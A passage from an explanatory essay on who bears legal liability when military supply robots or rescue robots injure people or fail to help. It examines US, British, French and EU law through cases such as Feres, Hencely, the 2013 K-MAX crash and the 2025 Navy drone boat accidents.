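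Ordinary criminal law covers a little more, since many countries punish negligent killing, but convictions are hard to get when several people contributed to an accident. In 2017, two US destroyers collided with merchant ships in separate accidents that killed 17 sailors. The Navy charged both captains with negligent homicide. It later withdrew every charge against one, and the other pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. Each ship had a full crew and a captain responsible for everything aboard. A prosecutor would find it even harder to divide the fault among an engineer, a lieutenant and an operator monitoring six robotic trucks.

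### The state's responsibility

State responsibility does not generally depend on proving that someone intended the harm. Under the rules that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state is responsible for breaches of international law by its armed forces, even when soldiers exceed their orders. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict must also pay compensation for violations "if the case demands". The state remains responsible when software steers the truck, because soldiers decided to send it and how to supervise it.

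This is of limited help to an injured villager. An army owes compensation under international law only for a violation, so it may owe nothing if it chose a safe speed, tested its software and still hit someone. The claim also normally belongs to the villager's government. In 2022 the International Court of Justice ordered Uganda to pay the Democratic Republic of the Congo $325 million for harm its forces caused in a war that had ended nearly twenty years earlier. The money went to the Congolese state, and individual victims depended on their government to pass it on.

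### Discipline

Dickinson suggests paying more attention to what she calls administrative accountability, meaning inquiries, non-criminal penalties and reforms within the armed forces. An officer can receive a reprimand or lose a command without anyone proving criminal intent, and the same inquiry can lead to changes in training or equipment. She acknowledges that this depends on officials being willing to do it.

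Commanders are sometimes held responsible when a crewed machine crashes. After an Osprey aircraft crashed in Hawaii in May 2015, killing two Marines, an inquiry recommended disciplinary or administrative action against the pilots, some of the aircrew and the squadron commander, according to *Billows of Dust, a Sudden 'Pop' and an Osprey Falls from the Sky* (2016). The commander was held to account for more than his own flying. An inquiry into a robot accident could likewise examine whoever set the route and the workload, so that the operator doesn't take all the blame.

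Discipline doesn't pay for anyone's surgery, though. For that, the victim needs a claim for compensation.

### Suing the United States

The US government can be sued only where it has agreed to be. In the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946, it agreed to be sued for many injuries that its employees cause. The Act makes the United States liable "in the same manner and to the same extent as a private individual" (quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Beck v. United States*, 2025). Several limits apply when a supply robot causes the injury.

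To win a claim against the government, the victim has to show that somebody was negligent or otherwise at fault. The Congressional Research Service (2007) notes that the government can't be held liable without fault (strict liability) and doesn't pay punitive damages. If the software made an error that no reasonable test would have revealed, the claim fails.

The discretionary function exception protects official choices based on policy. Courts ask whether the employee had a choice and, if so, whether it was the kind that involves weighing public goals such as cost, safety and military need. The decision to buy driverless trucks almost certainly qualifies. The exception doesn't cover a supervisor who stops watching the screen when a written rule requires it, because the rule leaves no choice, or one who is simply distracted, because that isn't a policy decision. An order that gives one soldier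 six trucks to supervise is a harder case. The government would argue that the order balanced safety against a shortage of soldiers, and it might well win.

The combatant activities exception bars claims that arise from the fighting in time of war. It can cover supply work as well as shooting. In *Johnson v. United States* (1948), a federal appeals court wrote that supplying ammunition to warships in a combat area would undoubtedly count. Delivering ammunition by robot at the front would presumably count too, but doing so on a training ground in peacetime would not.

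Claims that arise in a foreign country are excluded altogether, as the Congressional Research Service (2014) explains. The Supreme Court held in *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004) that this exclusion depends on where the injury happened, even if the mistake that caused it was made in the United States, so a victim injured abroad can't avoid it by blaming programmers in Virginia.

Finally, in *Feres v. United States* (1950), the Supreme Court itself barred service members from suing the government for injuries "incident to" military service. Lower courts have read those words very broadly. In *Beck*, Air Force sergeant Cameron Beck was off duty and riding his motorcycle home for lunch when a government van turned in front of him on a base in Missouri. The driver, a civilian employee distracted by her phone, pleaded guilty to a criminal charge and later said the accident was entirely her fault.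 His widow still couldn't sue the government, and in November 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear her case. Justice Thomas thought this was wrong even under *Feres*. He pointed to *Brooks v. United States* (1949), in which the Court had allowed a claim over an off-duty serviceman hit by a government truck. Justice Sotomayor called the results of *Feres* "deeply unfair" but wanted Congress to change them.

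Victims cannot recover damages by suing the operator or the commander personally. Such suits could succeed early in American history. In 1804, the Supreme Court ordered a navy captain to pay damages for seizing a neutral ship, although he had acted on orders and in good faith. Since 1988, however, a statute has substituted the United States as the defendant whenever a federal employee causes harm in the course of their job. This protects the employee even if one of the exceptions leaves the victim without compensation.

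### Suing the manufacturer

None of these exceptions protects a company directly, but contractors can borrow some of the government's protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a Marine helicopter pilot had drowned after a crash. His father argued that the escape hatch should have opened inwards, whereas the government's contract required it to open outwards. The Supreme Court reasoned that if the government can't be sued for choosing a design, a lawsuit over the same design shouldn't succeed against the company that built it. A manufacturer therefore has a defence if:

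1. the United States approved reasonably precise specifications;
2. what the company delivered matched those specifications; and
3. the company told the government about any dangers that it knew of and the government did not.

The defence generally doesn't cover a stock model that the military bought as is, or a feature that the specifications didn't address. In the Court's example, if the government orders an air conditioner and specifies only the cooling capacity, the manufacturer can still be liable for leaving out a safety feature.

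Many supply robots are probably more like the air conditioner than the hatch, because an army is likely to specify range, payload and speed and leave the company to work out how the software recognises a person at dusk. If the army had approved a design without thermal cameras after being warned that it would miss people in the dark, the company would have a good defence. Software updates complicate the second condition, because an updated robot may no longer match the design the army approved.

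For years, lower courts gave contractors in war zones much wider protection, until the U.S. Supreme Court ended it in *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (2026). In 2016, an employee of the contractor Fluor blew himself up at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan, killing five people. He was an Afghan who had built the bomb on the base with tools he didn't need for his job. Winston Hencely, an Army specialist who confronted him, was left permanently disabled. The Army found that Fluor had failed to supervise the man as its contract required. The appeals court threw out Hencely's claim because it arose from combatant activities under military command. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three. A contractor is protected when it does what the military ordered or authorised, but not when it departs from the military's instructions.

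A company that supplies or operates robots at the front is therefore more exposed than it was before April 2026. The dissenting justices objected that Fluor would defend itself by blaming the military, so a jury could end up judging wartime decisions and officers might have to testify about them. That is a real drawback, and it would arise with robots too, since a manufacturer's first defence will often be that an officer chose the wrong route. Courts have sometimes refused to hear such disputes for a different reason. In 2009 an appeals court dismissed a claim by the family of a soldier gravely injured when a contractor's truck overturned in an Iraqi fuel convoy, because the military had decided the convoy's route, speed and spacing. The Court did not address that reason in *Hencely*. Congress could restore the wider protection by statute, as the Congressional Research Service (2026) points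 out.

### Payments to foreign civilians

The Foreign Claims Act lets military claims commissions pay people abroad for injuries that US forces cause outside combat. The Act normally limits payments to $100,000, though the military can refer larger claims to the Treasury. The commission's decision is final, so a claimant who thinks the offer is too low can't appeal to a court.

The Act excludes harm that results "directly or indirectly" from US forces' acts in combat. It makes an exception for aircraft that malfunction on the way to or from a combat mission, but not for ground vehicles. A family might thus receive compensation if a falling cargo drone hit their house, but not if a cargo truck on the same mission did. Congress wrote the exception long before driverless trucks existed, and there is no obvious reason to keep the difference.

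Commanders can also make voluntary payments without admitting fault. In 2019 Congress authorised up to $3 million a year for these, but only for harm connected with the use of force, a description that does not fit a traffic accident well. The arrangements are better in allied countries covered by the NATO Status of Forces Agreement, where someone injured by a visiting force on duty can generally claim from their own government, which then recovers most of the cost from the visiting force's government.

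### One crushed leg, three victims

Suppose a driverless US Army truck turns at a junction at dusk and crushes the leg of a person standing beside a parked car. The software failed to recognise the person. The soldier supervising the truck had time to stop it but was reading a message on his phone. The army's contract specified the truck's speed and payload but left detecting people to the manufacturer.

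| Victim | Lawsuit against the United States | Other money from the government | Lawsuit against the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager in a country where US forces are fighting | No, because the injury happened abroad | Up to $100,000 in most cases, unless the army classes the delivery as combat | Possible, but difficult in practice |
| Soldier on duty at a base in Texas | No, because of *Feres* | Medical care and disability benefits | Possible, and probably the best chance of full damages |
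| Motorist on a public road in Texas | Yes | Rarely needed | Possible |

The villager has the weakest position, although he never accepted the risk. A commission officer from the same army will decide whether the trip was part of combat. The villager will probably be paid if the truck was carrying flour to a rear depot, but he may get nothing if it was carrying shells to a gun crew. He could sue the manufacturer in an American court, but he would need a lawyer there and evidence held by the company and the army. The court might also apply his own country's law.

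The soldier's case would be less certain if she had been off duty. Federal courts disagree about service members hurt on a base while off duty, so her claim could depend on which part of the country the base is in. If she sues the manufacturer, it will point to the supervisor's phone and say the army caused the accident.

The motorist first has to file a claim with the army within two years. If the army refuses it or doesn't decide within six months, she can sue, and a judge will hear the case without a jury. Her case is fairly easy to win because the supervisor was distracted by a phone. If the supervisor had been watching carefully but had no time to react, the motorist would have to find negligence somewhere else, perhaps in the testing. The army would answer that how much to test was a policy choice. She might then do better suing the manufacturer, because many states hold companies liable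 for defective products without proof of negligence.

### How Britain differs

British soldiers have been able to sue the government for negligence since 1987, when Parliament suspended a ban much like the one in *Feres*. Combat immunity, a rule made by judges, still bars negligence claims over active operations against an enemy.

*Smith v Ministry of Defence* (2013) tested how far that immunity goes. Some claims came from families of soldiers killed by roadside bombs in Iraq while travelling in Snatch Land Rovers, which were lightly armoured. Others concerned a British tank that fired on another British tank in 2003. The claimants said the ministry should have provided better vehicles, better training and equipment for recognising friendly tanks. The ministry asked the courts to dismiss the claims without a trial.

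The UK Supreme Court allowed the families' negligence claims to proceed, by four votes to three. It held that combat immunity should be interpreted narrowly and doesn't automatically cover decisions about equipment and training made far from the battlefield. It also held that soldiers abroad keep their right to life under the European Convention on Human Rights, though judges should give commanders wide discretion during operations. The dissenters feared that courts would come to supervise the conduct of war. The court did not decide whether the ministry had been negligent. In 2017 the defence secretary apologised to the mother of one of the dead soldiers.

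If the truck in Texas had been British and on a British base, the injured soldier could have sued the Ministry of Defence directly. In a war zone, her claim would be stronger if she blamed officials who bought trucks with poor cameras two years earlier than if she blamed an officer who sent one down a road under fire. This distinction seems sensible for most robot accidents, since people usually choose the sensors, the settings and the number of trucks per supervisor well before the fighting starts.

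Foreign civilians can also sue in Britain. In *Bici v Ministry of Defence* (2004), the High Court held the ministry liable to men from Kosovo whom British peacekeepers had shot. But combat immunity can defeat civilians' claims too, and since 2021 a statute has barred most injury claims over operations abroad if they are brought after more than six years.

### The K-MAX crash in 2013

From 2011, the US Marine Corps used K-MAX uncrewed cargo helicopters in Afghanistan to make hundreds of deliveries that would otherwise have gone by road or crewed aircraft. On the evening of 5 June 2013, a K-MAX left a large base in Helmand province with food rations for a smaller outpost. A Marine lieutenant commanded the mission, and contractors from Lockheed Martin operated the aircraft remotely. Kaman had built the helicopter, and Lockheed had supplied the system that let it fly without a crew.

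*Why pilots couldn't stop a Marine Corps drone helicopter from crashing* (Lamoth, 2014) reports that the crew expected a 15-mile-per-hour headwind near the landing zone, but the helicopter met a tailwind. The 2,000-pound load hanging beneath it in a net began to swing. The operators tried to turn the aircraft into the wind, but the swinging got worse and pulled it down. The $11.1 million helicopter was wrecked and its tail caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

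The first public account of the K-MAX helicopter crash in Afghanistan was misleading. A Marine spokesman said the aircraft had been delivering its cargo in autonomous mode without input from a pilot, according to KPBS's *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013). The Academy of Model Aeronautics' *K-MAX Unmanned Helicopter Crashes In Afghanistan* (2013) took this to rule out pilot error. That inference was natural but faulty, because someone who isn't steering can still be at fault for failing to step in.

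The investigators concluded that the crash was preventable and that the operators had intervened too late. People near the landing zone should have sent an updated weather report and warned the operators that the aircraft was out of control. The helicopter also couldn't recover by itself because of its "insufficient programming", according to the investigation report quoted in UAS Vision's *Tailwinds Caused K-Max Crash in Afghanistan*. The investigators recommended better communication with observers on the ground and training in how to deal with a swinging load.

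The public learned this about 14 months later, after The Washington Post obtained the report under the Freedom of Information Act. Lockheed referred questions to the military. The Marine Corps said it had changed its procedures to address all the findings. The published account does not indicate that anyone was disciplined or that Lockheed paid for the helicopter.

If the load had landed on a Marine, *Feres* would have barred a claim against the government, but under today's law he might have had two claims against Lockheed, one for its operators' late intervention and one for the programming. The Marine Corps presumably had not ordered the late intervention, so *Hencely* would support the first claim. The second would depend on whether the Marine Corps had approved precise specifications for how the software handled wind. If it had, Lockheed could be protected from that claim and still be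 liable for its operators' mistake.

### The drone boats off California in 2025

On 23 June 2025, the US Navy was testing drone boats from Replicator, a Pentagon programme to field thousands of drones quickly, at a harbour in California. Crewed boats were towing the drone boats out to sea, with the drone boats' engines in neutral and their self-driving software switched off. Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, excerpted in Isegoria's *The autonomy software wasn't supposed to be enabled* (2026), describes what happened next.

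One drone boat's self-driving mode came on while it was being towed. Its L3Harris software was set to keep 80 metres away from every other object, which was hardly possible on a towline. The drone sped off, still tied to the towboat, then swung from side to side in front of it until the towboat capsized and threw its captain into the water. He had no way to take control of the drone. It then turned and came back towards him, and another captain steered his own vessel between them. The incident lasted about three minutes, and the towboat captain escaped without serious injury.

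A safety investigation found that an operator on the dock had accidentally sent a message that disabled the lock on the self-driving mode. Engineers added a physical button to prevent accidental commands and made the boats prominently display their mode. L3Harris said the operator wasn't its employee.

The Navy told the public much less. It said that an "inadvertent command" had turned on the vehicle's engine, and that the team had paused for a safety review and was adding safety procedures. It didn't answer when asked whether a person or a technical fault had caused the command, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*.

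A few weeks later, in July, a drone boat stalled during another test off California. While officials tried to fix the software, a second drone boat hit it from the side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The boats came from rival companies, Saronic and BlackSea Technologies. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes the collision as apparently the first high-profile accident of its kind.

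The public found out about the accidents in August because Reuters obtained videos. Reuters reporter David Jeans cites an anonymous source with direct knowledge who blamed both on software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and the separate self-driving software. The Navy and both boat builders declined to comment.

The clearest consequence fell on a supplier, L3Harris, when the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit indefinitely paused its contract worth close to $20 million. The Navy office that bought the boats came under review after a series of setbacks. Its admiral had already lost his job, but the Navy attributed that to a complaint its inspector general had upheld, so his removal shouldn't be counted as a consequence of the accidents. The setbacks didn't end the programme's prospects. In June 2026 a Saronic boat rescued a helicopter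 crew from the sea (Novelly, 2026, *In apparent first, Navy drone boat rescues helicopter crew downed at sea*).

The Navy handled a crewed collision that same year very differently. In February 2025 the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman hit a merchant ship near Port Said, Egypt, and the Navy published its finding that the collision was avoidable and removed the commanding officer. The greater damage and danger explain part of the contrast, but the carrier also had a captain who could be held responsible. In California, one company built the boat, another wrote the software, somebody else pressed the wrong control, and the Navy ran the test. An armed force could fix this by naming one officer to answer for each robot mission, whoever supplied the hardware and software.

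### What an inquiry needs

Investigators have to reconstruct what the machine did, what people told it to do, and what each person could have known at the time.

| Record | What it can show | Why it mattered in these accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Command log | Who sent each instruction, when, and whether the robot received it | A single message from the dock unlocked the drone boat |
| Record of the driving mode | Whether a person or the software was in control | The K-MAX was flying itself until its operators stepped in |
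| Software version, settings and maps | What the robot was designed to do in that situation | The 80-metre rule made no sense on a towline |
| Sensor records | What the robot could detect | The K-MAX met a different wind from the one its crew expected |
| Staffing, training and contracts | Who was supervising, how many machines they had and who was supposed to do what | L3Harris denied employing the dock operator |

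These records are easy to lose. When the K-MAX crashed, the laptop recording flight data flew out of the cockpit window. A supply robot at the front may burn, or the enemy may capture it and read its log to learn where the supplies go. Sending encrypted copies to the rear whenever the robot has a link would reduce both risks. Even an undamaged robot can lose evidence if a technician updates its software, so the unit should save a copy of the software before anyone works on the robot. This is particularly important for software that learns, since it may behave differently after a few more trips.

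If the clocks used for the boat's log and the operator's log differ by two seconds, an order to stop may appear to come after a collision when it really came before. Where several companies supply the parts, the contract should require them to synchronise their records and hand them over after an accident. Neither the US directive on autonomous weapons nor EU machinery law requires an unarmed military carrier to keep such a log, so the contract may be the only way to require one.

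### Who may see the records

The American armed forces often conduct two investigations after a serious accident. One is a safety investigation, meant to prevent similar accidents, in which investigators can promise witnesses confidentiality so that they admit mistakes. The other is a command or legal investigation, which gathers evidence that the military can use for discipline and claims. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that the Freedom of Information Act doesn't require the government to release confidential statements made to safety investigators.

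The separation is reasonable, because the dock operator in California might not have admitted fault if he could have lost his career for it. But it leaves outsiders with partial accounts. After a fatal helicopter crash, the Army released a report with the safety board's analysis of the causes blacked out, according to Task & Purpose. The Marine Corps was more open about a 2024 helicopter crash and put a redacted command investigation on its public records site, according to 3rd Marine Aircraft Wing's *Third MAW completes February 2024 CH-53E mishap investigation*. Persistent outsiders can learn a great deal, but few injured people could do as much work as the Washington Post did for *War zones*. The newspaper spent a year using over 50,000 pages of accident reports and other records to count more than 400 major crashes of large US military drones since 2001.

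Secrecy can also hide negligence. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the widows of three civilians killed in an Air Force bomber crash asked for the accident report. The government refused, saying that its release would endanger national security, and the Supreme Court let the government withhold the report even from the judge. The report, made public decades later, described poor maintenance and contained little about the secret equipment aboard.

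In *Hencely*, by contrast, the Army's own findings about Fluor provided much of the injured soldier's case. Armed forces may become more reluctant to write such frank reports if the reports help people sue military suppliers. Someone independent, with the necessary security clearance, should therefore be able to see everything. Independent bodies already investigate civilian accidents. In August 2024 a motor yacht on Lake Erie ran over a US government science agency's 16-foot uncrewed research boat. The National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of that agency, found that the boat had been hard to detect and inadequately monitored (Schuler, 2026, *NTSB Calls for New Rules for Uncrewed Vessels After Lake Erie Collision*). The board issued six recommendations (Swanson, 2026, *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults 'Uncrewed Vessel' Watchstanding*). It took more than two years, although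 the accident's main harm was financial, so independent investigations can still be slow.

A military version could publish the basic facts of each accident, including who or what was driving, which commands the robot received and what has changed since, while withholding routes and radio frequencies. The army should also send them to the person who was hurt, in a language they can read. Anyone in the world may request US government records, but a villager who doesn't know the truck kept a log is unlikely to ask for it.

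## Who answers in law when a rescue robot does harm or fails to help?

Someone injured by a rescue robot can often claim compensation. In England, someone the robot overlooks, or who is never sent a robot, usually can't claim from the rescue service. The difference depends on whether the rescuers left the person worse off than if they had not responded, and has little to do with how badly they behaved.

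### Injured, missed or never reached

English common law, which judges develop case by case, imposes no general duty to rescue a stranger. The UK Supreme Court confirmed in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police* (2024) that the same rule applies to police and fire services as to private individuals in negligence claims.

| What happens | Compared with no rescue attempt, the victim is | Can the victim claim from an English rescue service? |
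|---|---|---|
| The robot pushes a slab onto a trapped person | Worse off | Yes, if the rescuers were careless |
| The robot drives past a trapped person | No worse off | Usually not |
| Nobody sends a robot | No worse off | Usually not |

The Court of Appeal's *Capital & Counties Plc v Hampshire County Council* (1997) held that a fire brigade isn't liable for arriving late, even if its crew carelessly misunderstood the call or got lost. The judges reasoned that it would be odd if a brigade that tried and failed owed more than one that never came. They also noted that people rely mainly on insurance to cover fire losses. That point is much weaker for someone trapped under a collapsed building, because insurance can't replace a life.

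### The sprinklers in Basingstoke

The Hampshire case began with a fire in the roof of an office building in March 1990. The sprinklers came on at 10:23. At 10:50 a fire officer had them turned off, although his crew had not yet found the source of the fire and the sprinklers were the only thing holding it back. By 12:10 the building was a total loss. The Court of Appeal held the fire brigade liable for the roughly £16 million of damage caused by turning off the sprinklers.

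In the same judgment, the court rejected two other claims. A London crew had left the scene of some small fires without checking the premises next door, which burned that evening. In West Yorkshire, a chapel burned down after four of the seven nearby hydrants failed and firefighters found the others too late or not at all. Both brigades had failed to help, but neither had made the fire worse.

A crawler would do the equivalent of turning off the sprinklers if it removed something that was keeping a victim alive, for example by knocking away a door wedged under a slab or pushing debris into the gap that lets in air. A camera's failure to detect the victim is more like the missing hydrants.

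The trial judge couldn't tell whether the Basingstoke building would have burned down if the brigade had never come. The Court of Appeal held that the brigade had to prove that the loss would have happened anyway, so this uncertainty counted against it. The ruling could help the family of a trapped person crushed by a robot, because it is often impossible to know how long that person would otherwise have lived.

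### When marking a space as empty makes things worse

A service that only overlooks a victim may still be liable if its mistake stops someone else from helping. The UK Supreme Court accepted this principle in *Tindall*. In March 2014 a driver, Martin Kendall, skidded on ice and tried to wave down traffic. Police arrived, and he left in an ambulance. The officers put out a warning sign and swept up debris, then took the sign away and left. Less than half an hour later another car skidded on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car, killing both drivers.

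Tindall's widow argued that without the police, Kendall would have gone on warning people. Her claim against them failed because they had no reason to know he had been warning anyone. But the judges agreed that a service owes a duty of care if it should foresee that its actions will put off another rescuer. They also said a court was wrong in 1997 to dismiss a claim against the coastguard, which had sent a Royal Navy helicopter to the wrong area while a group of canoeists was in trouble at sea, and four children died.

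A robot that marks a space as empty could have the same effect as the coastguard's directions. If only the fire service's own crew relies on the mark, a person the robot missed probably has no claim. But the service may be liable if neighbours stop digging or a separate rescue organisation skips the house, because it should expect people to act on its marks. To the person trapped, this distinction looks arbitrary. The judge in the coastguard case called it "nonsensical" to distinguish between misdirecting one's own helicopter and misdirecting the navy's. The UK Supreme Court disagreed because the coastguard and the navy were separate bodies with separate duties. A service should still share its marks, since they help other teams, but it could limit them to what the robot established, such as "no movement or sound detected in two minutes".

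A promise can also create a duty. In *Kent v Griffiths* (2000), an ambulance took 40 minutes to reach a woman with asthma, although call handlers had said it would arrive within a few minutes. She suffered brain damage, and the court held the ambulance service liable. A rescue robot's message that help will come in ten minutes could create a similar duty, particularly if the trapped person stops shouting to other rescuers. A safer message would say that rescuers know where the person is and ask the person to keep making noise if possible.

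Rescuers who owe no compensation may still have to account for what they did. After Tindall's death, a disciplinary tribunal found two of the officers guilty of misconduct and a third of gross misconduct, although prosecutors decided not to charge them.

### Immunity in the United States

American courts also generally recognise no duty to rescue a stranger. According to the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, someone who starts a rescue must take reasonable care. They are liable if their carelessness increases the danger, or if it harms someone who relied on their help. But many states have passed laws that protect emergency workers even when they carelessly make things worse.

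In California, public rescue workers and their employers are liable for injuries they cause while providing emergency services only if they acted in bad faith or with gross negligence. The law presumes they did neither, so the victim has to prove one or the other. Gross negligence means an extreme departure from ordinary care. A robot operator who forgets to check a second camera before pushing a beam has probably been negligent but not grossly negligent, whereas one who hears someone call out and pushes anyway could well be liable.

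The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 protects unpaid volunteers for charities and public bodies against claims for ordinary negligence, but it doesn't protect the organisations. Nor does it cover harm from driving a vehicle for which the state requires a licence or insurance. The Act therefore doesn't protect a volunteer who hits someone while driving a van to the disaster, though it probably does protect one who injures someone while steering a crawler robot through the rubble.

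Immunity makes it easier to recruit volunteers and stops rescuers from hesitating while someone suffocates. But these reasons apply mainly to split-second decisions, and are much less convincing for a fire chief who bought an untested robot a year before the rescue and had time to be careful.

### France punishes people who refuse to help

Under Article 223-6 of the French Penal Code, anyone who deliberately fails to help a person in danger faces up to five years in prison and a fine of €75,000, provided they could have helped without risk to themselves or others. In 2024 a court in Strasbourg gave a one-year suspended sentence to a former emergency operator who had mocked a young woman, Naomi Musenga, on the phone and sent no help. Musenga died later on the day she called.

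Robots weaken the excuse that a rescue was too dangerous, as they do when the victims are wounded soldiers. A commander who knows where someone is trapped would therefore find it hard to justify leaving an available robot unused. Sending the only robot to another victim isn't a deliberate refusal to help in the same sense, and an operator who overlooks someone hasn't refused at all.

French law also makes it easier for victims to get compensation from a public service. Since 1998 the Council of State, the highest administrative court, has required them to prove only ordinary fault in firefighting, not serious fault, so the owners of the Yorkshire chapel might well have won in France.

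### Software becomes a product on 9 December

It can be hard to prove that a rescuer was careless, so a victim may have a better chance suing the company that made the robot. Since 1985, EU law has made manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but lawyers disagreed about whether software counted as a product. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) settles this by listing software as a product, whether a company sells it separately or as part of a robot.

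The new rules cover products that companies first sell or supply in the EU after 8 December 2026. A crawler that a fire service bought in 2024 remains under the old rules, even if it hurts someone in 2027. The cutoff in the original text was 9 December, which would have left products first sold on that day under neither the old directive nor the new one. A correction in May 2026 moved the cutoff to 8 December.

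Each EU country must also put the directive into national law by 9 December, and many are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a law firm's survey from late summer, found that only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, while five countries had made no known public progress. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), an Austrian blog post, reports that the Austrian government had still not sent a bill to parliament five days before the deadline. A directive doesn't normally give one private party rights against another until national law includes it, so a victim in a late country may have to rely on the old law or sue the government for the delay.

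Northern Ireland has to adopt the new rules too, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*. The rest of the United Kingdom keeps its Consumer Protection Act of 1987.

### Proving that a robot was defective

A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect or as the law requires. Courts must consider the product's instructions, its foreseeable uses, and the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale.

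Victims rarely know how a robot's software works. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can therefore ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results. In some situations the court must also presume part of the case unless the company disproves it:

| What the court presumes | When | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The company fails to disclose relevant evidence | It won't hand over tests of its victim detector |
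| A defect | The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The robot has no working stop function |
| A defect | The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary or foreseeable use | The robot drives off without a command |
| That the defect caused the harm | The claimant has established the defect, and the harm is typical of it | A faulty force limiter lets the robot crush someone |
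| A defect, the causal link, or both | Proof is excessively difficult, and what the claimant alleges is likely | Experts can't work out why the software missed a motionless person |

National laws may apply the last presumption differently. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", and courts may have to decide whether the directive allows that.

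The directive could also help people whom a robot fails to find. If a product's whole purpose is to prevent damage, the court must consider any failure to achieve that purpose. A person who has no claim against the fire service might therefore have one against the maker of a victim detector. The claim would still be hard to win. If the maker had clearly said that the detector finds nine survivors out of ten, one miss wouldn't prove a defect. The claimant would also need to show that earlier detection would have prevented the harm.

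A company can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. Countries may remove this defence, and Finland will continue to exclude it. A company can't avoid liability by blaming a faulty software update, or the lack of one needed for safety, if it still controlled updates.

The directive leaves a gap for experimental robots. It covers only products supplied or first used in the course of a commercial activity, and it excludes free, open-source software developed outside such an activity. A university that takes its own prototype to an earthquake without charge would probably fall outside the directive. A company that sells a robot containing the same free code is liable for the whole robot, including that code.

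### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, for claims that depend on fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, the proposal would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases and order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. This could have helped victims sue those who use AI as well as those who make it.

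The Commission formally withdrew the proposal in October 2025. That December, Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee voted overwhelmingly not to challenge the withdrawal in court (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*). Members of the European Parliament called for its revival in 2026. Commissioner Jozef Síkela defended the withdrawal in October, saying that national governments had been very reluctant and no agreement was in sight, and pointing to the AI Act and the new product rules (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). As of early December 2026, the proposal remains withdrawn.

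Product liability rules can't fully replace the EU's withdrawn proposal for an AI Liability Directive. They don't apply to a fire service that carelessly uses a robot with no defect, so the victim has to prove fault under national law. But the proposal might not have helped much with robots that search rubble, because it let courts order disclosure of evidence only for high-risk AI, and the AI Act's list of high-risk emergency uses doesn't include software that only steers a robot through debris.

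### One crushed survivor, seven possible defendants

In June 2027, a block of flats collapses in an EU city. The fire service sends in a crawling robot it bought that spring. The software marks a space behind a fallen beam as empty, so the operator directs the robot to push past the beam. A slab drops into the space and kills a woman who had survived the collapse.

| Possible defendant | Why the family might sue | Main obstacle |
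|---|---|---|
| Fire service | It carelessly made her situation worse | Proving carelessness, or overcoming immunity |
| Operator or search leader | They gave the order or set the rules for pushing debris | In many countries the employer pays instead |
| Volunteer engineer who advised the team | The engineer carelessly said the beam was safe to move | Laws that protect volunteers |
| Robot manufacturer, based in South Korea | The robot was defective | Proving a defect, or getting the court to presume one |
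| Company that imported the robot into the EU | It is liable alongside a manufacturer outside the EU | The same as for the manufacturer |
| Small firm that wrote the detection software | A defective component made the robot defective | It may be able to blame the robot's design |
| Owner of the building | Illegal building work caused the collapse | The owner will say that the robot killed her |

The case against the fire service depends on whether it was reasonable to trust the software. Suppose one space in ten contains a person, and the software detects 90% of those people and marks 95% of the empty spaces as empty. Out of 1,000 spaces, 100 contain someone, and the software wrongly marks 10 of these as empty. It also marks 855 of the 900 empty spaces as empty, so 10 of the 865 spaces marked empty, or about one in 87, contain a person.

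A service that knew these figures could foresee that pushing debris into many "empty" spaces would eventually hurt someone. If the robot could have listened at the gap for a minute first, skipping that step looks careless, though it would be easier to defend if the crew could hear another victim running out of air behind the beam. A service that never asked the manufacturer for the figures was already careless when it bought the robot.

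If evidence showed that the woman had only a 40% chance of surviving without the push, an English court would probably find that she would have died anyway, and her family would recover little or nothing for her death. French courts can award damages for a lost chance, so the family might receive roughly 40% of full damages there. If nobody could estimate her chances, the Hampshire ruling suggests that an English fire service would lose, because it couldn't prove that she would have died anyway.

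The manufacturer will argue that the operator caused the death. Under the European Union's directive, the operator's part in the death doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the family if the robot was also defective, although the manufacturer can try to recover a share from the fire service under national law. A warning in the manual that spaces marked "empty" may contain people would help the manufacturer more, but not if the robot's screen showed "empty" in solid green with no sign of doubt, because operators under pressure will foreseeably trust the screen.

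The software firm has a good defence if it designed its detector to use a microphone and the manufacturer removed the microphone to save weight. If the defect was in the software, the family can claim from the firm, the manufacturer or both. A small software firm can use a contract to protect itself from a later claim by the manufacturer, but not to limit what it owes the family.

The owner of a collapsed building may be liable for trapping someone inside. Rescuers often make mistakes under pressure, so a court may treat an ordinary mistake as a foreseeable result of the collapse and hold the owner liable for that harm too. If the mistake is serious, the court can find that the owner is not liable for the harm it causes. In *Knightley v Johns* (1982), a driver caused a crash in a tunnel, and a police inspector then sent officers on motorcycles against the traffic, which led to a second crash.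 An English court held that the driver was not responsible for the second crash.

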